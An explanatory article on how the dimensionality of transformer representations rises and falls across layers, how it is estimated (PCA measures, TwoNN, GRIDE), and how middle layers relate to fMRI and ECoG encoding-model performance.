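# How the Dimensionality of Representations Changes Across Transformer Layers, and How Layers Compare with Brain Activity

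## What is being compared: model layers and brain recordings

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them through a stack of layers, then uses the result to predict the next word. Researchers can measure the dimensionality of each layer, which is the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary. In several language models, dimensionality rises towards the middle of the stack and falls again towards the end. Researchers can also test how well each layer's vectors predict the brain activity of someone listening to the same text, and the middle layers often predict it best. Some researchers think the two patterns have a common cause.

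### One sentence in a transformer

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "Better late than", after which a language model might give "never" a high probability. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. At this point, "late" has the same vector in every text.

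Context comes in through the layers. Each layer has two parts, in the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give. Attention moves information between tokens: it takes something from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the current one, which is how the vector at "than" comes to carry traces of "Better late". A small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the *residual stream*:

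$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + f_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer's two parts compute from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector $x_\ell$ is the token's *representation* at that layer, often called its *hidden state*.

The length of each token's vector, called its *extrinsic dimension*, is 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 12,288 in the largest model of Meta's OPT family. This length is the same at every layer, so when dimensionality changes with depth, the vectors are using more or less of the same space. Each layer updates the vector by addition, but it can still remove information by adding the negative of what is already there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

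After the last layer, a final step (the unembedding) turns the vector at "than" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the next token is in fact "never", the model's *surprisal* at that point is

$$-\log p(\text{never} \mid \text{Better late than})$$

With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to minimize surprisal over a huge body of text.

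Surprisal is normally computed for a whole model, but researchers can also compute it for a single layer by fitting a simple map from that layer's vectors directly to the vocabulary. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) did this for six language models in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. In all six, surprisal fell from layer to layer and was lowest at the last, as expected of models trained to predict the next token.

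Measuring a layer's dimensionality requires a cloud of points, preferably one per text. The usual choice is the vector of the text's last token. In a left-to-right model, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text. Using the last token also gives one vector per passage even when passages with the same number of words split into different numbers of tokens. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, took 10,000 passages of 20 words each and kept the last token's vector at every layer, which gives one cloud of 10,000 points per layer. The model also uses the last token's vector to predict the next word, so in late layers this vector may hold as much about the continuation as about the text itself.

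### What fMRI and ECoG record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, but the body supplies more than they need, so the blood in an active region becomes richer in oxygen. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. Each image contains one number for each *voxel*, a small block of the brain. In the dataset that LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, a voxel is a cube 2.6 millimetres on a side, and the scanner takes one image every two seconds. Cheng and colleagues analysed roughly 90,000 voxels in each of three participants from this dataset.

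The fMRI signal is slow. It peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after a burst of activity and takes 12 to 15 seconds to return to baseline, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, a review of the method. A storyteller says about six words between one image and the next. By the time the response to a word such as "never" peaks, the listener has heard another fifteen words or more, and a single image mixes the responses to dozens of words. The signal is also weak relative to the noise, usually changing by 0.5 to 1.5% outside the primary visual cortex.

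Electrocorticography (ECoG) tracks brain activity much faster than fMRI, but the data are much harder to obtain. It records electrical activity from electrodes in direct contact with the brain, which requires surgery, so the participants are patients who need the electrodes anyway. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings from nine people being monitored for epilepsy who listened to a 30-minute podcast of just over 5,000 words. The dataset covers 1,330 electrodes, some of them below the brain's surface, each sampled 512 times per second. Analysts commonly reduce each electrode's signal to its power between 70 and 200 hertz, the high-gamma band, which they treat as a measure of local neuronal activity. Clinicians chose the electrode positions for medical reasons alone, so coverage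 differs from patient to patient. The podcast is also short compared with the about twenty hours that the three fMRI participants heard.

### Building an encoding model

An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts a brain recording from a description of what the person was hearing. When that description is a language model's vectors, the regression's accuracy measures how much of the brain's response the vectors account for. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) set out a procedure that Cheng and colleagues later reused. The original data came from three people listening to podcast stories, with about 33,000 brain images per person, each providing one measurement per voxel.

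The researchers first run the transcript through the language model, with the preceding text as context for each word, and save each word's vector at one chosen layer. This produces a table with one row per word and one column per number in the vector.

This table has about three rows per second, while the scanner produces one image every two seconds. Averaging the words within each two-second window would separate words that fall just before and just after a boundary. LeBel and colleagues instead place each word's vector at the midpoint of the word, smooth the series over time with a standard signal-processing filter (the Lanczos filter), and take the smoothed values at the times when the scanner took its images. A word on a boundary then counts equally towards both images.

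To account for the delay in the blood response, the researchers make four copies of the resampled table, shift them by one, two, three and four scans (2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds), and put them side by side. The regression can then fit separate weights for each copy, so the researchers don't have to assume that the blood response has the same shape everywhere in the brain.

The fitting itself uses *ridge regression*, separately for each voxel. If $y$ is the voxel's measured signal over time and $X$ the table with its four copies, ridge regression looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

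$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and researchers choose its strength $\alpha$ by testing values on parts of the training data held out of the fit. Without the penalty, the weights would be close to useless because $X$ has so many columns, many of them similar. Four copies of a 768-number vector make 3,072 columns. For the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, $X$ has 36,864 columns, more than the 33,000 images available to fit the weights. Antonello and colleagues suspect that this is why encoding performance stopped improving in models above roughly 30 billion parameters. Comparing models of different widths therefore mixes up the quality of the vectors with the difficulty of the regression. Layers of one model all have the same width, so this problem affects comparisons between them less.

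Finally, the researchers test the model on stories not used in the fitting. For each voxel, they compute the predicted signal and correlate it over time with the measured one. This correlation is the *encoding performance*. It is 1 when the prediction tracks the signal perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. A layer's score is usually an average over all of cortex, which is low because much of cortex has little to do with language. In one participant, Antonello and colleagues reached 0.82 in the best voxels, while the best layers in the study by Cheng and colleagues average somewhere above 0.1.

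The noise matters here as well, since even a perfect model could not predict random fluctuation. The highest correlation that any model could reach in a given voxel is its *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, researchers play the same test story several times: whatever recurs is signal, and whatever differs between repeats counts as noise. With $N$ repeats, signal power $SP$ and noise power $NP$, Antonello and colleagues compute the ceiling for the averaged response as

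$$CC_{max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}}$$

Suppose the noise variance in a voxel is four times the signal variance. The ceiling is about 0.45 for a single playing of the story and about 0.85 for an average over ten playings. A raw correlation of 0.4 would be close to the ceiling in the first case and less than half of it in the second. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling puts voxels on a common scale. After this correction, Antonello and colleagues found that their predictions were close to the maximum in the precuneus and parts of the temporal lobe, but well below it in the angular gyrus, a region often associated with meaning. The correction matters less for comparing layers, because every layer is tested on the same voxels with the same ceilings.

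A high score can still come from something other than language. Antonello and colleagues noticed that a model whose context grows from the start of a story implicitly carries information about how long the scan has been running. The signal in some voxels drifts during the first minute or so of a scan, and the regression can use the timing information to predict this drift. This inflated measured performance by up to 20% in some brain areas, mostly early auditory ones, and more for early layers than for late ones. They therefore excluded the first 100 seconds of every test story from the scoring.

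ECoG records electrical activity directly, so researchers don't have to allow for a delayed blood response. They fit a separate regression for each electrode at each of many time offsets around the onset of a word. Cheng and colleagues used 128 offsets, from two seconds before onset to two seconds after, and reported the best result. Picking the best of 128 probably inflates the scores slightly, but it does so for every layer. Other details also differ between laboratories, which makes absolute scores hard to compare across studies. For example, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) sums the word vectors within each 1.5-second scan and uses the current scan plus the five before it.

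### Dimensionality and the middle layers

A sheet of paper hanging in a room occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any spot on the sheet, one for how far along it is and one for how far up. This is still true if the sheet is bent into a curve. The room's three dimensions correspond to the extrinsic dimension of a model's vectors, and the sheet's two correspond to their *intrinsic dimension*. The *linear effective dimension* corresponds to the number of straight axes needed to describe the sheet, which is two if it is flat and three if it is curved. Similarly, a layer's 10,000 points can lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

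The layer that best predicts brain recordings is often not the output layer. In GPT-2, Antonello and Huth found that encoding performance peaks at 60 to 80% of the model's depth and then falls steeply. One popular explanation of why language models predict brain activity is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly guesses its next input and learns from its errors. On that view, the layer that best predicts the next word should also match the brain very well. Cheng and Antonello propose a different explanation. In an *abstraction phase*, early and middle layers build up features of the text's meaning and structure. In a *prediction phase*, later layers narrow these down to a prediction of the next token. On their account, the brain resembles the model most where the two phases meet, which is also where intrinsic dimension peaks.

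A correlation between dimensionality and encoding performance, however strong, cannot show why the two are related, because features that capture a lot about language tend to do well at everything. Antonello and Huth found that, across 97 sets of language features, encoding performance correlated at 0.85 with the ability to predict the next word. It also correlated at 0.78 with the ability to predict the internal features of an English-to-German translation system, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

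Researchers therefore draw on several other kinds of evidence. They measure trained models to find where dimensionality peaks, and vary the text or the amount of training to find what the peak depends on. To find out what a layer holds, they train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict a property such as sentence structure from the layer's vectors. Interventions come closest to a causal test. In *brain-tuning*, researchers train a model further so that it predicts brain recordings better, then check whether its dimensionality has gone up. In the opposite experiment, they give random features a high dimensionality without any training on language, then measure how well those features predict brain recordings.

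## How the dimensionality of a representation is measured

A thousand points spread evenly around a circle on a flat page have an extrinsic dimension of 2, because each point has two coordinates. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on the circle. Their linear effective dimension is 2, because the points vary equally along both axes of the page. If the same circle were in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its extrinsic dimension would be 4,096, but the other two would stay the same.

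Rolling up a sheet of paper leaves its intrinsic dimension at 2, but raises its linear effective dimension to nearly 3 if the roll is about as long as it is thick. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) scattered 2,500 points over such a roll and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 2.01 using only the distances between near neighbours. The gap between the two measures can be much larger. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a curve that keeps turning in new directions can extend along every axis and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

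Mathematicians call shapes like these *manifolds*. They can curve, but any small enough patch is nearly flat. A manifold has a definite dimension, but *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finite set of points does not, because a one-dimensional curve can always pass through every point if it bends sharply enough. Intrinsic dimension is therefore a property of the shape that the points come from, and estimating it requires an assumption about how sharply that shape bends.

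In research on language models, "intrinsic dimension" can also describe a model's *parameters* or a fine-tuning task. In this sense, it is the smallest number of independent adjustments to the weights with which the model can still learn the task well. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the dimension of representations. It cites findings that fine-tuning needs only a low-dimensional set of weight changes, which is the rationale for LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank updates in place of the full weight matrices. Those findings are about how a model learns, whereas the dimension of its representations changes from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed, and can be high even if fine-tuning needs very few adjustments.

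### Counting straight directions

Linear measures begin with principal component analysis (PCA). After subtracting the average vector from every point, PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these directions, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix. Linear measures differ in how they turn this list of variances into one number.

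The simplest way is to count how many directions, starting with the largest, it takes to reach a fixed share of the total variance. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello set the share at 99%. They also computed the *participation ratio*:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and $D$ if it is split equally among $D$ directions. It need not be a whole number.

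The *effective rank* uses each direction's share of the total variance, $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$. The entropy of these shares is the *matrix entropy*, and the effective rank is its exponential:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad d_{ER} = e^{H}$$

An effective rank of 20 means the variance is as spread out, by this measure, as if it were split equally among 20 directions.

These measures can give very different answers for the same cloud. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000 and 100 others have a variance of 1 each, for a total of 1,100. The participation ratio is $1{,}100^2 / (1{,}000^2 + 100)$, or about 1.2. For the effective rank, the large direction has a 0.91 share of the variance and each small one has a 0.0009 share, so the entropy is about 0.72 and the effective rank is about 2.1. The 99% rule requires directions whose variances add up to 1,089, so it counts the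 large direction and 89 of the small ones, 90 in total.

| Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Directions for 99% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 directions of 1 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 directions of 1, one of 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 90 |
| 100 directions of 1, one of 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1 |

Adding the high-variance direction cuts the participation ratio from 100 to 1.2, even though the cloud now varies in one more direction. The number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance falls more slowly, but it also reaches 1 if the added direction's variance is large enough.

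This matters because some transformers have a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. If such a coordinate also varies a lot from text to text, it acts like the large direction in the example, and the layer's participation ratio could fall close to 1 even though the rest of the vector varies as much as before. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant has little effect on the ratio, since subtracting the average vector removes nearly all of it.

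The count also depends on the cut-off. With a threshold of 90% instead of 99%, the count for the middle row of the table would be 1. Binnie and colleagues describe several other rules for choosing which directions to keep, and warn that the result can be very sensitive to the value chosen. One rule keeps every direction whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest variance. With that fraction set at 5%, the count for the same row would also be 1.

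Linear measures also have a ceiling, because $N$ points can vary in at most $N - 1$ directions once the average has been subtracted. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, computed participation ratios from 200 prompts per condition, so no result could exceed 199, although each vector was thousands of numbers long. The main differences between conditions remained when Vera repeated the calculation with as few as 25 prompts. With 10,000 texts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the vector length sets the ceiling instead.

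PCA can also measure the intrinsic dimension of a curved shape if researchers apply it to one small patch at a time. On a ten-degree arc of the circle, a single direction accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, so the count is 1, the circle's intrinsic dimension. The other way to measure intrinsic dimension uses the distances from each point to its neighbours.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

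If points are evenly spread, the number within a given distance of any one of them grows with that distance at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the distance includes about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

*TwoNN*, the method that Facco and colleagues introduced, uses only two distances per point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. Their ratio is $\mu = r_2 / r_1$. Suppose that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. For $\mu$ to exceed some value $x$, the nearest neighbour has to lie in a smaller ball with radius $r_2/x$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the smaller ball has a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the volume:

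$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

Facco and colleagues derive the same formula from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The formula doesn't depend on the density of the points, because packing them more tightly shrinks the distances to the first and second neighbours by the same factor. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

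To estimate $d$, researchers can look for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. The probability density of a ratio is $d\mu^{-d-1}$. Multiplying the densities for $N$ points, taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

For four points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3, the natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.095, 0.182, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to 0.589. The estimate is 4/0.589, or about 6.8.

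Four points are too few for a reliable estimate. The formula is biased upwards in small samples, and *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives a corrected version with $N - 1$ in the numerator. The corrected estimate for the four points is 5.1, but the paper's variance formula implies a standard error of about 70% of the true dimension. With 10,000 points, the correction is negligible and the standard error is about 1%, though this covers only random sampling error, not error from violated assumptions.

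A single large ratio can lower the estimate. Without the point whose ratio is 1.3, the example gives 9.2 rather than 6.8. Facco and colleagues had the same problem with a 20-dimensional test dataset with many outliers, where TwoNN gave 6.05. They fit a straight line to the distribution of ratios rather than using the formula above. Leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised their estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the result for the rolled-up sheet.

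An older estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses more neighbours. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, write it as

$$\hat{m}_K(z) = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \ln \frac{T_K(z)}{T_j(z)}\right]^{-1}$$

where $T_j(z)$ is the distance from the point $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The formula compares the distance to the $K$-th neighbour with the distances to all the nearer ones. If the nearer neighbours are almost as far away as the $K$-th, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high. Each point gets its own estimate, and the average over all points is the result for the layer.

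The estimate depends on how researchers take this average. With $K = 2$, the estimate at each point is $1/\ln\mu$, and averaging this over the four example points gives 10.1, compared with 6.8 from the TwoNN formula. The TwoNN formula averages the logarithms before inverting the result, so points with ratios very close to 1 have less influence. The difference shrinks as $K$ grows.

Denti and colleagues developed *GRIDE*, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, as an extension of TwoNN. It also uses one ratio per point, but the researcher can choose which neighbours to compare. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues use the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$, the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour divided by the distance to the $k$-th. The ball that reaches the $2k$-th neighbour contains twice as many neighbours as the ball that reaches the $k$-th, so it should have about twice the volume, and $\mu$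 should be around $2^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. On a flat sheet, where $d = 2$, the larger ball's radius should be about 41% greater. If it is only 5% greater, the dimension is about 14.

The exact probability density of the ratio is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)} \; \mu^{-(2k-1)d-1} \left(\mu^d - 1\right)^{k-1}$$

The beta function $B(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. With $k = 1$, the formula reduces to the one for TwoNN. For larger $k$, the best $d$ has no simple formula, so a computer searches for the value that maximizes the product of these densities over all points.

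These estimators usually agree with each other better than they agree with linear measures. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, report a participation ratio of about 158 for a model that turns sentences into vectors, but a Levina-Bickel estimate of about 10.6. A strongly curved cloud could produce this gap, because bending a cloud spreads it along more straight directions without increasing the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. The participation ratio can also be lower than the number of coordinates. It is 1.2 for the cloud with one variance of 1,000, although locating a point in that cloud takes 101 coordinates.

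### Choosing the neighbourhood size

Noise can inflate estimates of intrinsic dimension that rely on small neighbourhoods. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to each coordinate. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. With so many points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that most of the distance between them came from the noise, which varied in all three dimensions.

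More data can make the estimate less accurate. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave the correct dimension, 2, on subsets of about 1,000 points. With larger subsets, neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose. With very small subsets it fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. Raising $k$ in GRIDE enlarges the neighbourhood without discarding data.

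Large neighbourhoods cause the opposite problem. On the rolled-up sheet, a big enough neighbourhood includes points on the next turn of the roll, which are close in a straight line but far away along the sheet. Including them pushes the estimate up towards 3.

Researchers therefore repeat the estimate for many values of $k$ and look for a plateau, a range over which the result hardly changes. This is called a *scale analysis*. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues tried successive powers of 2, plotted the estimates for a few representative layers, and picked a value on the plateau by eye. They used the same $k$ for every layer of a given model and text collection, most often 16, 32 or 64. With $k = 32$, GRIDE compares the distances from each point to its 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours among 10,000 points.

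Choosing $k$ by eye leaves some room for judgement. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues used $k = 32$ for Pythia-6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, on passages from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used $k = 16$ for the same model and collection. For WavLM, a speech model whose early and late layers had no common plateau, they set $k$ to 2 for roughly the first third of the layers and to 1 for the rest. With $k = 1$, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN and has no extra protection against noise.

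To see whether their choice of $k$ mattered, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello halved and doubled it and checked which layer had the highest intrinsic dimension. For their six language models, the results were:

| Model | Number of layers | Peak with $k$ halved | Peak with original $k$ | Peak with $k$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
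| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The peak moves by at most two layers, except in Pythia-410M, where it moves by four. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello explain that the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the estimates can shift the maximum. Two layers is still a sixth of the depth of a 12-layer model, so the position of the peak is less certain in the small models than in the large ones.

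The check is fairly easy to pass, because they chose $k$ from a plateau where the estimates were stable, and a factor of two is small compared with the full range they scanned, from 1 to 4,096. It shows that the peak does not depend on the exact choice of $k$ within the plateau, but not that the plateau gives the right dimension. Estimates also do not always plateau. In vision models, Yu and colleagues found that the Levina-Bickel estimate fell as the neighbourhood grew. Two studies that use different neighbourhood sizes may therefore report different dimensions for the same layer.

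### Limits of the estimators

TwoNN and GRIDE both require the density of points to be roughly constant within each neighbourhood. GRIDE with $k = 32$ requires this as far as the 64th neighbour, while TwoNN requires it only as far as the second. Denti and colleagues describe GRIDE's assumption as stricter, although the two studies that apply GRIDE to language models describe it as relaxing TwoNN's assumption. But GRIDE is less sensitive to noise, and its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

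Real text may well break this assumption. Last-token vectors could cluster, for example by the passage's topic or final word. A neighbourhood that extends beyond the edge of a cluster would then include both a dense region and a nearly empty one.

In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are not very close to it. Suppose that 10,000 points fill a $d$-dimensional ball evenly. The distance from the centre within which one expects to find a single point is $10{,}000^{-1/d}$ of the ball's radius. This is 1% in two dimensions, 40% in ten and 83% in 50. A "local" neighbourhood in 50 dimensions therefore covers most of the width of the cloud, and keeping it small requires a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension.

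For this reason, Denti and colleagues advise treating high estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. Estimates for language models are typically in the tens, which is high enough for underestimation to matter. If underestimation were the only error, it would be largest in the layers with the highest dimension, so it would make a real peak look lower but would not create a false one. Comparisons between layers are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers, although differences in noise and clustering between layers could also affect them.

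The available tests don't show how large these errors are for language models. The benchmark shapes that Binnie and colleagues used have intrinsic dimensions from 1 to 70, which covers the relevant range, but they lie in spaces of at most 96 dimensions, while a language model's vectors have hundreds or thousands. Binnie and colleagues also found that the best settings for benchmark shapes are often overfitted to them, so an estimator that does well on these shapes may do worse on other data.

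Robinson and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether token embeddings lie on a manifold at all. Their objection may not apply to later layers, where each vector also depends on context. But vectors from different kinds of text could still lie on surfaces of different dimensions. If half of the points came from a 10-dimensional surface and half from a separate 30-dimensional one, TwoNN would give a dimension of 15, which is wrong for both halves.

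### Many texts or one text

The measured dimension also depends on which vectors are in the cloud. Studies of language models use two kinds of cloud. The first contains one vector from each of many texts, usually the last token's, and its dimension reflects how much the layer's vectors vary between texts. The second contains the vectors of all the tokens in one text, and its dimension reflects how much those vectors differ from each other. Researchers typically average this second dimension over many texts.

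Measuring dimension within a text and across texts can give opposite results for the same layer. If a layer gives every token in a text the same vector, but a different one for each text, there is no variation within a text, while the dimension across texts can be high. The reverse happens in the token embeddings before the first layer if 10,000 texts all end in the word "the". The last-token vectors are identical, so there is no variation across texts, although the tokens within each text still differ. TwoNN and GRIDE could not run on these last-token vectors, because all the distances between them would be zero.

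To measure variation across texts, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections. They split each 50,000 into five sets of 10,000 to see how much the estimate varied between sets. The passages could end mid-sentence. For two of their models, they repeated the measurement on passages of 128 tokens and got very similar results.

A single text gives far fewer points, one for each token. The vectors of twenty tokens can vary in at most 19 directions, however many components each vector has, so longer texts can score higher just because they have more tokens. With so few points to work with, researchers generally use linear measures such as matrix entropy and effective rank. A drop in these measures in the middle layers is called a *compression valley*, and it can occur at the same depth as a peak in intrinsic dimension across texts.

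One unusual token can also dominate a cloud this small. Suppose that 20 tokens have vectors at right angles to each other, 19 of length 1 and one of length 100. The effective rank, computed without first subtracting the average vector, is about 1.02. Without the long vector, it would be 19.

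## How dimensionality changes from layer to layer in trained models

### Image and protein networks

Dimensionality rises and falls in image classifiers as well as in language models. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer and found that it rose over the early layers, then fell progressively towards the output. In every layer it was orders of magnitude below the number of units. They did not find the same pattern when they used PCA, or in untrained networks or networks trained on randomized labels. The intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer also predicted a network's classification accuracy on the test set.

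The fall makes sense for a classifier because its output only has to identify a category, so late layers can drop the differences between two pictures of the same breed of dog. The rise is harder to explain, since a network cannot add information that the image did not contain. According to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), such a rise can come from the measurement, especially near the input. For example, if 10,000 points are scattered over a square and the square is stretched into a strip a million times as long as it is wide, neighbouring points end up about 100 widths apart along the strip. The distances between them then depend almost entirely on their positions along its length, so an estimator based on neighbours gives a dimension of 1. Undoing the stretch brings the estimate back to 2 without adding any information. A network that scales down one dominant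 feature of its input, such as overall brightness, could raise the measured dimension in the same way. In the paper's networks, trained on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, intrinsic dimension fell from layer to layer with no initial rise.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a more complicated profile in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. Intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers, fell in the middle ones, and then either stayed roughly level or formed a second, shallow peak. They found that the layers in the low stretch after the first peak best represented the meaning of the data. They proposed using this minimum, which can be found without labelled examples, to choose a layer for other tasks. They tested only one language model, on one dataset.

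### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied language in much more detail, using five models from different families (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B). Each has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so differences in depth or width cannot explain differences between their profiles. For every layer, they ran GRIDE on the last-token vectors of 20-token passages from BookCorpus (novels), the Pile, and WikiText (text from Wikipedia).

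Intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 in all five models, compared with 4,096 available dimensions. In Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Pythia, the peak began around layer 6 or 7, about a fifth of the way through the model, and was mostly over by layer 20, about three-fifths of the way through. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

These boundaries depend on a convention, and a different one would make the peak wider or narrower. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues put the end of the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, where intrinsic dimension is falling fastest. They put the start where the curve reached about the same height on the way up.

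All five models also had a second peak near the output, which was lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues did not analyse it further. The second peak fits the two-phase account somewhat poorly, because a model that is narrowing the text's features down to a single prediction might be expected to lose dimensions steadily. But the vectors also have to separate many possible next tokens, which could take extra dimensions.

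The choice of text changed the height of the main peak but hardly changed where it began. BookCorpus, a collection of novels in lower case, gave the lowest intrinsic dimension in every model. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest this is because it is the least like the models' training data. The novels may also be less varied than the Pile, which mixes code, research papers and web pages.

On WikiText, Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters had similar profiles, but the larger models had higher peaks. The three models' vectors have 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers respectively, and the peak did not grow in proportion to vector length. It grew much more from the smallest model to the middle one than from the middle one to the largest.

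The late peak appears to be common to OPT models. In the six models that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello measured, intrinsic dimension peaked at 62 to 75% of the depth in the three OPT models and at 25 to 50% in the three Pythia models. OPT is the only one of the five families in the larger comparison that encodes word positions with absolute rather than rotary embeddings. It also uses a different activation function in its feed-forward networks and was trained on different data, so the cause of the late peak can't be determined from this comparison.

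### The valley within a prompt

Dimensionality within a single text often follows the opposite pattern. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) reports that matrix entropy falls and then rises again towards the output, forming a "compression valley".

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts often showed only mild compression. Entropy dropped markedly after the model added those outputs to the residual stream, so the valley is mainly a property of that stream. They interpret the drop as a form of filtering, in which the residual path smooths out unnecessary details.

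*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a more mechanical explanation. In the middle layers of many transformers, the first token's vector becomes extremely long because of very large values called *massive activations*. The first token can also be an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of later tokens' attention even when it has little to do with their meaning. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention sinks and compression valleys emerged together when the first token's vector grew to an extreme length.

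They also prove that massive activations must compress the representation. A simple version of the argument starts with the squared length of the first token's vector. Suppose it is $c$ times the squared lengths of all the other vectors added together. Without subtracting the average vector, the largest direction's share of the total is then at least

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

whatever the other vectors look like. If $c$ is 100, a single direction accounts for at least 99%. Even in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the effective rank could be no higher than about 1.13. Subtracting the average vector makes little difference, because in a long prompt the average contains only a small part of any one token's vector.

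This would also explain where Skean and colleagues found the drop. Once a layer adds an enormous vector to the residual stream, that vector stays in the running total until a later layer cancels it, even if the layers in between output nothing unusual.

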